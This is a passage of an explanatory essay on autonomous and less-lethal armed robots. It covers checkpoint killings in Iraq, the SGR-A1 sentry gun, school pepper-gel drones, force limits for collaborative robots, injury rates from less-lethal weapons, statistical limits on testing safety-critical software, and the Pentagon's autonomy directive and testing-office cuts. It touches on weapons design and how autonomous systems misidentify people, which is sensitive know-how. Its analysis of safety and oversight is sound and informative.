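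Soldiers also misread civilians. A text in *Iraq, Use of Force by United States Forces in Occupied Iraq*, from the ICRC's legal casebook, attributes some deadly confusion to a lack of interpreters and a poor understanding of Iraqi hand gestures. Inkstick's *How feelings make military checkpoints more dangerous* describes a study of 154 declassified incident reports, in which avoiding eye contact or swaying into the wrong lane could lead to a civilian's death. Software trained on soldiers' judgements of "suspicious" behaviour could learn the same errors.

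The less severe steps could also kill. In Ramadi in June 2005, a car kept coming at 40 to 45 miles an hour despite hand signals, and a Marine fired at its front grille from about 100 metres, when it was five or six seconds away. Seven of the eleven civilians inside died, including two children. According to the military log, the shots meant to disable the car probably passed through it close to the floor, where the family had put the children. Chiarelli cautioned that warning shots can also ricochet and hit someone.

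Better procedures seem to have helped a lot. Macdonald (2006), reporting for Reuters, cites American military figures showing that civilian deaths in these incidents fell from seven a week in 2005 to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. Early in 2006 there were about ten incidents a day, and the military said that 5% ended in an Iraqi's death and 11% in an injury. In one week that June, about 50 incidents caused a single injury. The number of incidents had fallen by less than a third, so most of the improvement came from incidents becoming less harmful. However, the military chose an unusually good week to publicise. The Bureau counted 320 more civilian deaths between May 2006 and the end of 2009, or about 1.7 a week, which is above the June figure but far below the 2005 rate.

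The published figures do not show which change helped most, but what investigators found after American troops shot dead an Italian intelligence agent, Nicola Calipari, in March 2005 gives some indication. According to Human Rights Watch (2005), the unit had no signs telling drivers to slow down, had not put out its rubber speed bumps and had no training in running that kind of checkpoint. A speed bump slows even a driver who can't read, or who can't hear or see well, and it gives the soldiers more time for every later step.

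According to UN figures, at least 205 civilians were killed in Afghanistan between 2008 and 2013 in similar incidents involving international and Afghan government forces. The Harvard clinic notes that, according to the international force's own statistics, the problem lay in how troops assessed threats, not in the type of weapon they then used. Weaker weapons would have reduced the injuries but not the number of mistakes.

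### A sentry gun and a school drone

South Korea's SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea, includes some of these steps. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that it can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night, give spoken warnings and recognise a surrender, such as a person dropping a weapon and raising their hands. Its machine gun has a range of 800 metres. Samsung's sales material, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, also offers rubber bullets and a sound device powerful enough to make intruders nauseous. If the same gun can fire rubber or live rounds, a loading mistake can make a less-lethal step lethal, so separate launchers would be safer.

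Accounts differ on whether the gun needs human approval to fire. Human Rights Watch (2012) and Samsung say it fires if a human grants the command. Velez-Green thinks it can also fire by itself unless an operator stops it. Part of the evidence for this is a Samsung engineer's statement that a human "should" make the final decision, which fits either account. Velez-Green argues that waiting for approval could let waves of attackers overrun the border. This argument is less convincing for a lone person on foot, who would need almost half an hour to come within range after the gun detects them at two miles. That is plenty of time for an operator to decide.

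Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the border zone as an enemy, on the grounds that no civilians are there. Velez-Green says that most refugees from the North travel through China, but some might not. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (Dunnigan, 2008) reports that South Korea halted plans for armed robots on parts of the border after a year-long test, because the sensors failed to detect refugees and soldiers trying to cross. A refugee's only protection is the gun's ability to recognise surrender, which works only if the refugee understands how to signal it. No public test results show how often the gun recognises a surrender correctly.

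American schools have begun to install less-lethal drones. Campus Guardian Angel, a system from the Texas company Mithril Defense, keeps small drones in boxes inside a school, and human pilots in Austin fly them when someone raises an alarm. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) describes the first installation, at Deltona High School in Florida. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. It has never used the drones in a real shooting, and it says it won't wait for police permission in an emergency.

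According to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), if a student is walking down a corridor with a gun, the pilots talk to them through the drone's two-way radio. If someone is already shooting, the pilots go straight to pepper gel or fly the drone into the attacker. Skipping the warning makes sense then, because the pilots already have the evidence it is meant to produce. In a false alarm like the one at Kenwood High School, talking first would give the student a chance to explain and the pilot a chance to see that the object is a bag of crisps.

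A plain-clothes officer, or a teacher who has taken the attacker's gun, could be mistaken for the attacker, since either may be the only armed person on camera while shots are heard. According to Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, the drone company has a "threat tracker" to find and follow the attacker, and liaison staff who talk to the police and teachers. The company aims to incapacitate the attacker within 60 seconds. Kenneth Trump, a school-security consultant, told the outlet that there are "so many variables, and a high risk of unintended consequences".

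American troops in Iraq tested lasers as a less-lethal way to get drivers' attention. Sergeant Graham Phillips told the Harvard clinic that shining a laser on the ground in front of a car usually stopped it, and that aiming at the windscreen usually stopped cars that kept going. Troops fired warning shots only after that. The US Marine Corps says that its less-lethal equipment should minimise the risk of serious injury but does not limit Marines' use of lethal force in self-defence (DSIAC's *USMC*).

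### A ceiling built into the machine

A designer can also make a robot too weak to cause serious injury, whatever its software does. Factory robots that work beside people already have numerical limits for this. According to Inmotion's *Collaborative Robot Safety Standards*, the limits come from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, which became part of the main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, in 2025. Under these limits, accidental contact should cause neither pain nor injury. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, says researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people to find the threshold of pain for 29 areas of the body.

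The force limits depend on the kind of contact. In the definitions Certifico reproduces, quasi-static contact is where the robot can clamp part of the body against something, and transient contact is where the person can recoil. For the chest, Inmotion's *Cobot Safety* gives a limit of 140 newtons for clamping, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and roughly twice that for a brief bump.

To turn a force limit into an energy limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. Pushing a spring of stiffness k in by a distance x takes a force F = kx and stores an energy of ½kx². Replacing x with F/k gives:

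E = F² / 2k

With a limit of 280 newtons for a bump and an assumed chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, E = 280² / 50,000, or about 1.6 joules. A 1-kilogram object has that much energy at 1.8 metres a second, the speed of a brisk walk. The school drone weighs about a kilogram, and CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that it can ram an attacker at 60 miles an hour as a last resort. At that speed it has about 360 joules of energy, about 230 times as much. Not all of that would go into the chest, since the drone might break up or glance off, but the impact would still be far outside the factory limits.

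A robot meant to restrain someone can't simply adopt these limits. Holding a person counts as clamping, so the lower limit of 140 newtons applies. Many adults can push harder than that, so the robot would have to let go or exceed the limit. The limits also concern pain where the robot touches the body. They don't cover a person who can't breathe because something has pressed on their chest for several minutes, or one who falls while struggling. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how researchers measured the pain thresholds by pressing slowly with a small plunger, which is very different from a struggle on a staircase. The specification excludes non-industrial robots, though CSA Group's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere.

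Limiting a robot's strength doesn't limit the harm that what it carries can do. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the robot-safety specialist Roberta Nelson Shea asks whether a weak robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. The same question applies to a weak robot with a pepper-spray launcher.

Force limits are much more useful for blocking. A light, padded robot with small motors can stand in a doorway, and a frightened person can push it aside. It doesn't need to determine whether the person is deaf, lost or hostile, because its motors are too weak to seriously hurt them in any of those cases. An intruder can push it aside too, so it can give a guard time to arrive but can't replace one.

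### What less-lethal weapons do to people

In 2017 Rohini Haar and colleagues reviewed the medical literature since 1990 on the effects of rubber bullets, plastic bullets and similar rounds (which police and soldiers call kinetic impact projectiles). They found reports of 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 (about 3%) died and 300 (about 15%) were permanently disabled. Hits to the head and neck caused around half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the disabilities. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA 2022) cites a review by Physicians for Human Rights with almost the same totals, with 1,925 people injured, of whom 53 died and 294 were permanently disabled.

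These percentages cover only injured people described in the medical literature. People who are only bruised by a projectile rarely appear there, so the risk per hit is probably lower. Nobody knows how much lower, because there is no reliable count of hits.

More recent studies do not fill this gap, though they show that the injuries have continued. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients whom one hospital treated within 48 hours during the protests after George Floyd's death. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a 2024 review, finds a long and continuing series of eye injuries from rounds that release many rubber pieces at once.

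Crowd-control projectiles are hard to automate safely because they are dangerous at both short and long range. Physicians for Human Rights' *Health Impacts of Crowd-Control Weapons* warns that they are likely to be lethal at close range and are inaccurate from afar, so they hit bystanders and vulnerable parts of the body. An interlock could stop a robot from firing when someone is too near or too far, but a person could still duck into the path of the round.

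Pepper spray and tear gas need separate figures, so the 3% death rate for projectiles shouldn't be applied to a drone that sprays pepper gel. Haar, Iacopino and colleagues note in *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* that people generally consider these irritants safe, although numerous reports describe serious injuries.

### If weaker force is used more often

Suppose police wrongly use lethal force on ten people and half of them, five people, die. If police instead wrongly use projectiles on fifty people and 3% die, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, but they have harmed five times as many people. If 15% are permanently disabled, that is seven or eight of the fifty. At these rates, police would have to wrongly use projectiles on about 167 people before the expected deaths equalled those from the ten shootings. The numbers of uses and the 50% death rate are invented,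 and the 3% is probably too high for people who are merely hit.

This comparison assumes that the weaker weapon replaces the gun. If police keep making the same ten wrongful shootings and add fifty wrongful uses of projectiles when they would otherwise have talked or waited, the total rises from 5 deaths to 6.5. Avoiding a wrongful shooting prevents half a death on average, so the projectiles reduce deaths only if they prevent more than three of the ten shootings.

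Opponents of armed police robots expect that much of the force the robots use would not otherwise have been used. The Policing Project reports their concern that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them, as well as their worries about misfires and hacking. The Swiss review warns that when doctors and officials underreport injuries, police may keep using the weapons that caused them, and do so more and more freely. This is plausible, but it is not a measured effect. There is more direct evidence from Iraq that people overuse a milder step. A military police spokesman there called unwarranted warning shots one of the worst problems facing American forces, and said that soldiers were "using that way too often".

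Supporters reply that distance lets officers use an irritant where they would otherwise use a gun. Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, told CBS News that an officer should never have to risk their life doing something a drone can do, and that officers are shot in about half of mass shootings. Marston sells the drones, but Chris Curran, an education policy researcher at the University of Florida, also told Straight Arrow News that they could make the response safer for police.

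The supporters' argument is strongest when someone is already shooting, because police would otherwise respond with guns and the drone is likely to replace some of that force. It is much weaker for a patrol robot that meets trespassers, since a human guard would usually have called out or phoned the police. To find out which effect is larger, a police department would have to record every use of a robot's weapon, including threats and misses, and compare its total use of force with that of similar departments without such robots.

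## How much testing would show that it is safe enough?

A police department can't record how its robots use force until it deploys them, so a buyer has to rely on tests before then. Even if a security robot meets 1,000 people in trials and never wrongly uses its pepper spray, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the robot wrongly uses force in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a wrongful use is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

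(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot makes no errors in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound for small medical trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With ten patients, the exact bound is 26% and the shortcut gives 30%, but with a few hundred the two are almost the same.

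To show with 95% confidence that a robot wrongly uses force in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, a tester needs about 300,000 encounters with no such error. If each robot meets ten people a night (an illustrative figure), one robot would take 82 years, and a hundred robots with identical software would take 300 nights. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, and the total rises to 460,000 encounters.

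A robot that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. A robot twice as good as required, which wrongly uses force once in every 200,000 encounters on average, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without doing so. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot would have to be almost 60 times as good as required.

Testing a robot only on harmless people also doesn't measure how often it misses threats, since a robot with an empty spray canister would pass. The buyer needs a separate trial with staged attackers. By the same rule, if the robot missed none of 300 attackers, its miss rate would be below 1%.

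### When the test finds a failure

A single wrongful use raises the bound by more than half. The table assumes that nobody changes the robot during the test.

| Wrongful uses seen | Encounters needed to show fewer than 1 in 100,000 | Upper bound if the test ends at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 1.6 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 2.1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 2.6 in 100,000 |

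When testing reveals a fault, engineers will want to repair it. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied what should happen next, with nuclear reactor shutdown software as their example. The operator wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. One proposal was to fix the fault after any failure, treat the software as new and run the same test again.

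That gives the software no credit for its earlier successes, but it also ignores an early failure as possible evidence of careless work or an overcomplicated design. Under Littlewood and Wright's own rule, software that fails on the 1,000th demand needs 5,635 further failure-free demands after repair, but only 2,033 if it fails at the very end of the first test. They also point out that almost any system will pass eventually if its makers can keep repeating the same test. A robot that wrongly used force in exactly one encounter in 100,000 would have a better-than-even chance of passing the 300,000-encounter test within 14 attempts.

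Littlewood and Wright's rule still assumes that the repair did not make things worse, but a repair can add a new fault that is more dangerous than the old one.

### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three applies only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) lists several, including that trials are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the mix of inputs in use is identical to the mix in the test, not just similar. In one of its examples, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode in the software. If that combination never occurred in the test but sometimes occurs in the buyer's system, a long test record without failures won't predict the failures there.

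Suppose that a robot makes no mistakes with most people but wrongly sprays 1% of those who carry tools at night. If such people make up one in 1,000 test encounters, the robot's error rate in the test is one in 100,000. At a depot where they make up one in 20 encounters, the same robot's error rate would be one in 2,000, which is fifty times higher.

The same arithmetic shows that a large test may reveal little about a small group. Only 300 of 300,000 encounters would involve people with tools at night, so even if the robot made no errors in those 300, its error rate with that group could plausibly be as high as 1%. Drug-safety specialists face a similar problem when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can apply the rule of three separately to groups such as age bands. Robot buyers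 could likewise ask for test results for each group.

Independent trials are also hard to arrange. If ten actors each cross a yard 30,000 times, the tester learns a lot about how the robot responds to those ten people but less about how it would respond to others. Noticing every failure requires a record of what happened and someone who can judge whether the force was justified. The Ukrainian drones that reportedly searched for their own targets near Chasiv Yar sent back no video, so nobody could have counted their mistakes.

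### Driving as a comparison

Driverless cars have the same statistical problem, but with better data. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

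That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Google's cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could be enough to measure rates of injuries and minor crashes, because these are much more common than deaths. An armed robot's makers can similarly keep the weapon locked and count how often the software wrongly requests force. These requests are more common than wrongful uses and hurt nobody, but they don't show how people would have reacted to the spray or how often a guard would have stopped it.

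Carmakers also have a benchmark to beat, the crash rate of human drivers. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often guards or soldiers wrongly use force per encounter, so testers cannot check whether a robot is "as safe as a person."

### Software that must almost never fail

One wrongful use in 100,000 encounters is a modest target by engineering standards. The American fuze standard allows one safety failure before arming per million fuzes, and it would take three million trials without a failure to show that a design meets it. Airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

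*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. If a system may fail in only one of every billion ten-hour missions, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years.

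Butler and Finelli considered two shortcuts and rejected both. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, fixing six bugs reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the wait for the 23rd alone would be about 340,000 years.

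The other shortcut is to run several separately written versions of the software and multiply their failure rates. This requires evidence that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would predict. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

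Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first, or other very good reasons to trust the program. A British defence reliability manual on the Safety and Reliability Society's website repeats the 50% result.

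Debugging also becomes less productive, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In the command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

A maker's good record helps less than one might expect. If a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. They also explain why testing under extra stress, which works in other kinds of engineering, doesn't work for software. Engineers can load a beam with ten tonnes to show that it will hold five, but a program that handles a difficult input correctly may still fail on an easier one.

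Some engineers reject these arguments because they think it makes no sense to give design faults a probability, while others have used them to defend certifying software without any reliability figure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagreed with both groups and found their own basic conclusion still valid after 20 years. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because that depends on the system and the budget. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

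A fleet of security robots could accumulate 300,000 encounters. An air-defence crew may track as many aircraft in peacetime, but almost none of them will resemble the damaged, silent or jammed aircraft that crews have shot down in war.

### What each stage of testing can find

Since no single test is enough, developers use a series of them, usually from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic.

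Component tests check each part separately, such as a lock on a vibrating table or a classifier with labelled pictures. They are good at finding parts that don't meet their specification, but often miss mistakes in the specification or in how parts work together. They also miss rare faults. Each of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had to pass 200 tests. By the rule of three, passing that many tests excludes only failure rates above 1.5%, which is about twenty times the average rate the programs turned out to have.

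Simulation lets engineers run hundreds of thousands of encounters quickly, including ones too dangerous to stage. The British manual describes checking software against a simulator of the real world, or running the same tests on a separately built version and comparing the answers. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. But they warned that confidence in the results then depends on the test software and on the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each response was correct.

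The reactor's operator and regulator both accepted that the simulator produced realistic emergencies and that they could tell whether the software had handled each one properly. Neither is easy to establish for a robot that meets people. The simulated people do only what a programmer has thought of, and an oracle has to judge whether spraying each of them was justified. If the oracle misses one wrongful use in ten at random, the bound rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 in 100,000. But if it always counts force against people with toy guns as justified, even a million simulated encounters will not reveal that error.

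Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the robot's real computer, and often its sensors and locks, to a simulated world. It can find slow processors, electrical interference and messages that arrive in the wrong order. Running the real equipment can also expose dependencies that nobody knew about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not use GPS at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Hardware-in-the-loop testing still misses whatever the simulated world leaves out, such as mud on the lens.

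On a live range, the complete machine fires at targets in real weather. This can reveal recoil that shakes a camera or a fuze that fails on impact, but the test conditions may be too easy. Testers usually fired the M85 bomblet onto hard ground, for example. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by POGO, an American group that campaigns for government oversight, reports that Congress required live-fire testing by law in 1986 after unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley armoured vehicle survived attack. Range safety rules also keep bystanders away, so these tests reveal little about the people a weapon is most likely to hit by mistake.

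Operational tests use ordinary crews and, ideally, opponents who are free to deceive the machine. During the South Korean border trial, people trying to cross undetected exposed the weakness of the sensors. In Patriot tests, errors like those of 2003 still occurred when events departed from the script. Such trials are expensive, so there may be only a few dozen, and opponents pick the hardest cases instead of typical ones. The results therefore don't give an error rate, but one successful trick is enough to show that a weakness exists.

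Finding a weakness helps only if someone corrects it. Exercises had revealed identification faults before the Patriot shootdowns, but nobody had corrected them.

Monitoring after fielding is the only stage that tests the robot with the real mix of people, weather and enemies. Camacho recommends recording unfamiliar inputs, low confidence scores and every safeguard activation, then using these records to improve the system. But the public or nearby soldiers become part of the test. One way to reduce the danger is to begin with the weapon locked, review each request for force and unlock the weapon only after enough encounters without errors.

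### What changes when the software has learned

An engineer can read a conventional program to find which conditions change its behaviour, then test each one. Engineers cannot read these conditions from a neural network, so testers may sample carefully by weather and time of day but miss something else that the network reacts to. The Air Force's targeting program, for example, could not handle a change of viewing angle. It would have scored well on a test set that left out that change, as its training data did.

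Simulation can hide such gaps too. If developers use the same simulator to train and test a network, the network may learn features that exist only in the simulator, such as the way it draws shadows. Developers can check for this by staging a sample of the simulated encounters for real and comparing the results case by case. If the robot makes mistakes in the yard that it didn't make in the simulator, the 300,000 simulated successes are weak evidence of how it will perform there.

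After every software update, it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies. Suppose a fleet of a hundred robots has 1,000 encounters a day in total and receives new software every month. Each version collects about 30,000 encounters, so even a perfect record shows only that its error rate is below one in 10,000. The fleet could run for years without ever showing that the version in use has an error rate below one in 100,000.

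Engineers can replay recorded encounters through each new version of the software. This is a form of regression testing, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires after changes to a system. Replay is good at catching errors that an update introduces in familiar situations. But a recorded person can't respond to what the new version does differently, and developers who reuse the same recordings may tune the software to them. Changing one part at a time helps, because evidence that a mechanical lock works still holds when only the recognition model changes.

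Software that keeps learning after delivery is even harder to show to be safe by testing. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions include a constant probability of failure and no influence of one trial on the next, and a robot that learns from each encounter violates both. A clean record then comes from a series of slightly different versions of the robot, none of which is the version that will be used next. Homeland Security Newswire makes the same point about certification, which shows only that a system met certain requirements at one time and under specified conditions. It adds that an enemy can use camouflage and deception to distort what an adaptive weapon learns.

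Camacho describes a compromise in which one copy of the model controls the machine while another learns alongside it. The learning copy takes over only after it meets preset criteria. Engineers can therefore test each change as a separate update, but the robot adapts more slowly to new enemy tactics.

### Safety cases and proofs

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the principle that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a system's makers have to state exactly what they claim about it. Britain's Ministry of Defence took a similar approach when it began asking contractors for "software reliability cases" instead of relying on prescribed coding practices.

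Breaking a claim into parts can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose testers want to show that a robot wrongly sprays someone in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters. Its launcher works only if the software requests force and a guard agrees. If the software makes no wrong requests in 3,000 encounters, testers can show that it makes them less than once in 1,000 encounters. If the guard then rejects all 300 wrong requests in a separate test, it wrongly agrees less than once in 100 requests. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 100,000, with about 90% confidence, after 3,300 trials instead of 300,000.

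Multiplying the two error rates works only if the 300 false requests are as convincing as the software's real mistakes, which may happen in the same scenes that fool the guard. If the guard wrongly accepts one in ten of those mistakes, the true rate is one in 10,000. Testers would need about 300,000 encounters to collect 300 real mistakes from software that makes one in every 1,000 encounters, and that is the number they were trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle with separate versions of a program. Testers can collect mistakes faster by searching for scenes that fool the software, but they will mostly find the types of mistake they know how to look for.

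A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a small component without any trials. Littlewood and Strigini's examples include proving that a program produces a certain output only if two modules agree. For the robot, engineers could prove that the launcher's control program never opens the lock without both a request and an approval. A component this simple may have no faults, and a proof is good evidence that it has none.

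A proof applies to a description of the system, however, and the description can be wrong. For example, it may list a guard as the only source of an approval signal that a short circuit can also produce. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that the tools for proving properties of software had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. There is also no formal definition of "a person who means harm" that a proof could use. Proofs are therefore most useful for locks, time limits and permissions, and testers can then use their encounters to test recognition and the guard.

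Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that it is usually impossible to be certain of a safety claim, and that expert judgement will probably remain part of safety cases. It therefore matters who the experts are and whether they depend on the robot's maker.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

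In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks major weapons. According to CBS News, Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers felt they had no clear and independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. By law, no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval.

In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He called some of its work redundant and not required by law, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In the memo, he also ordered the office's contractor support to end within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year.

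The Government Accountability Office, known as GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review in June 2026. It counted authorised posts instead of people, and so described a larger cut, from 126 civilian posts to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) sets out its findings:

- Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.
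- The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266.
- By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons.
- The remaining staff had more programmes each, often outside their own fields, with particular gaps in electronic warfare.

The fall from 265 to 173 programmes overstates the loss of scrutiny, because some had finished testing, merged or ended. The gap in electronic warfare may matter more for armed robots, since that field includes jamming and false signals.

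GAO concluded that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a confirmed case of this. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the office's second opinions might get worse, but that safety would not necessarily suffer. The armed services still run their own tests and may well find the most dangerous faults. But they also want the weapons, so an outside tester is most useful for choosing difficult scenarios and reporting bad results. Hegseth has defended faster purchasing as a deliberate trade-off: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

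By August 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from public view, including ones that had been online for years. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that publishing them helps ensure that the military fixes dangerous faults before they hurt its own troops.

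The official's concern is reasonable for an armed robot, because a detailed test report could show an enemy how to fool it. But outsiders could judge a safety claim from much less sensitive facts, such as how many trials the testers ran, how many failures they saw and whether the software has changed since.

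## What do the rules require of designers, and who checks?

The rules for an armed robot depend mostly on who owns it. A robot that belongs to the US military has to meet the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If a Californian police force owned the same robot, elected officials would have to publicly approve its use. A private warehouse that owned it would mainly have to follow general workplace and machinery law. No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets.

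### What the Pentagon's directive asks of a design

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 applies to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Department of Defense develops, buys or uses, including non-lethal ones. It excludes mines and unguided munitions, so it would not cover a self-destructing bomblet like the M85. It also applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require changing the definitions.

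The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Its other requirements are more specific. For example, a weapon must stay within its commander's limits on time and area, or else stop or get input from the operator.

The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they must take and which the machine will take by itself. They must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed this information.

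Testing must be realistic, include opponents who adapt, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After the first round of operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and they must identify any new "operating state". For the perimeter robot that lost its link and then its camera, "link lost" is an operating state. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again. This rule is sensible because an update can remove an important protection without adding a state, for example by letting the robot unlock its own launcher when the link returns.

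The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software, which is valuable when a weapon malfunctions in the field. A wider Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, treats AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

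The directive requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it sets none. The designer of an autonomous weapon has to persuade reviewers that the evidence gives "sufficient confidence", rather than meet a fixed failure rate as a fuze designer does.

### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before it enters service. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the earlier review and the acquisition chief for the later one. Their main checks are as follows:

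| Subject | Before development | Before service |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Controls, training and procedures have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps to the limits, or stops or asks | No separate check |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, and a monitoring scheme looks for changes that could cause failures |
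| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Correcting bad behaviour | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The later review doesn't separately check the limits on time and area, but the directive's general policy still requires tests to give confidence that the weapon stays within them. A weapon that has passed needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

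Four kinds of weapon don't need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they aim only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as a jammer that brings down a drone.

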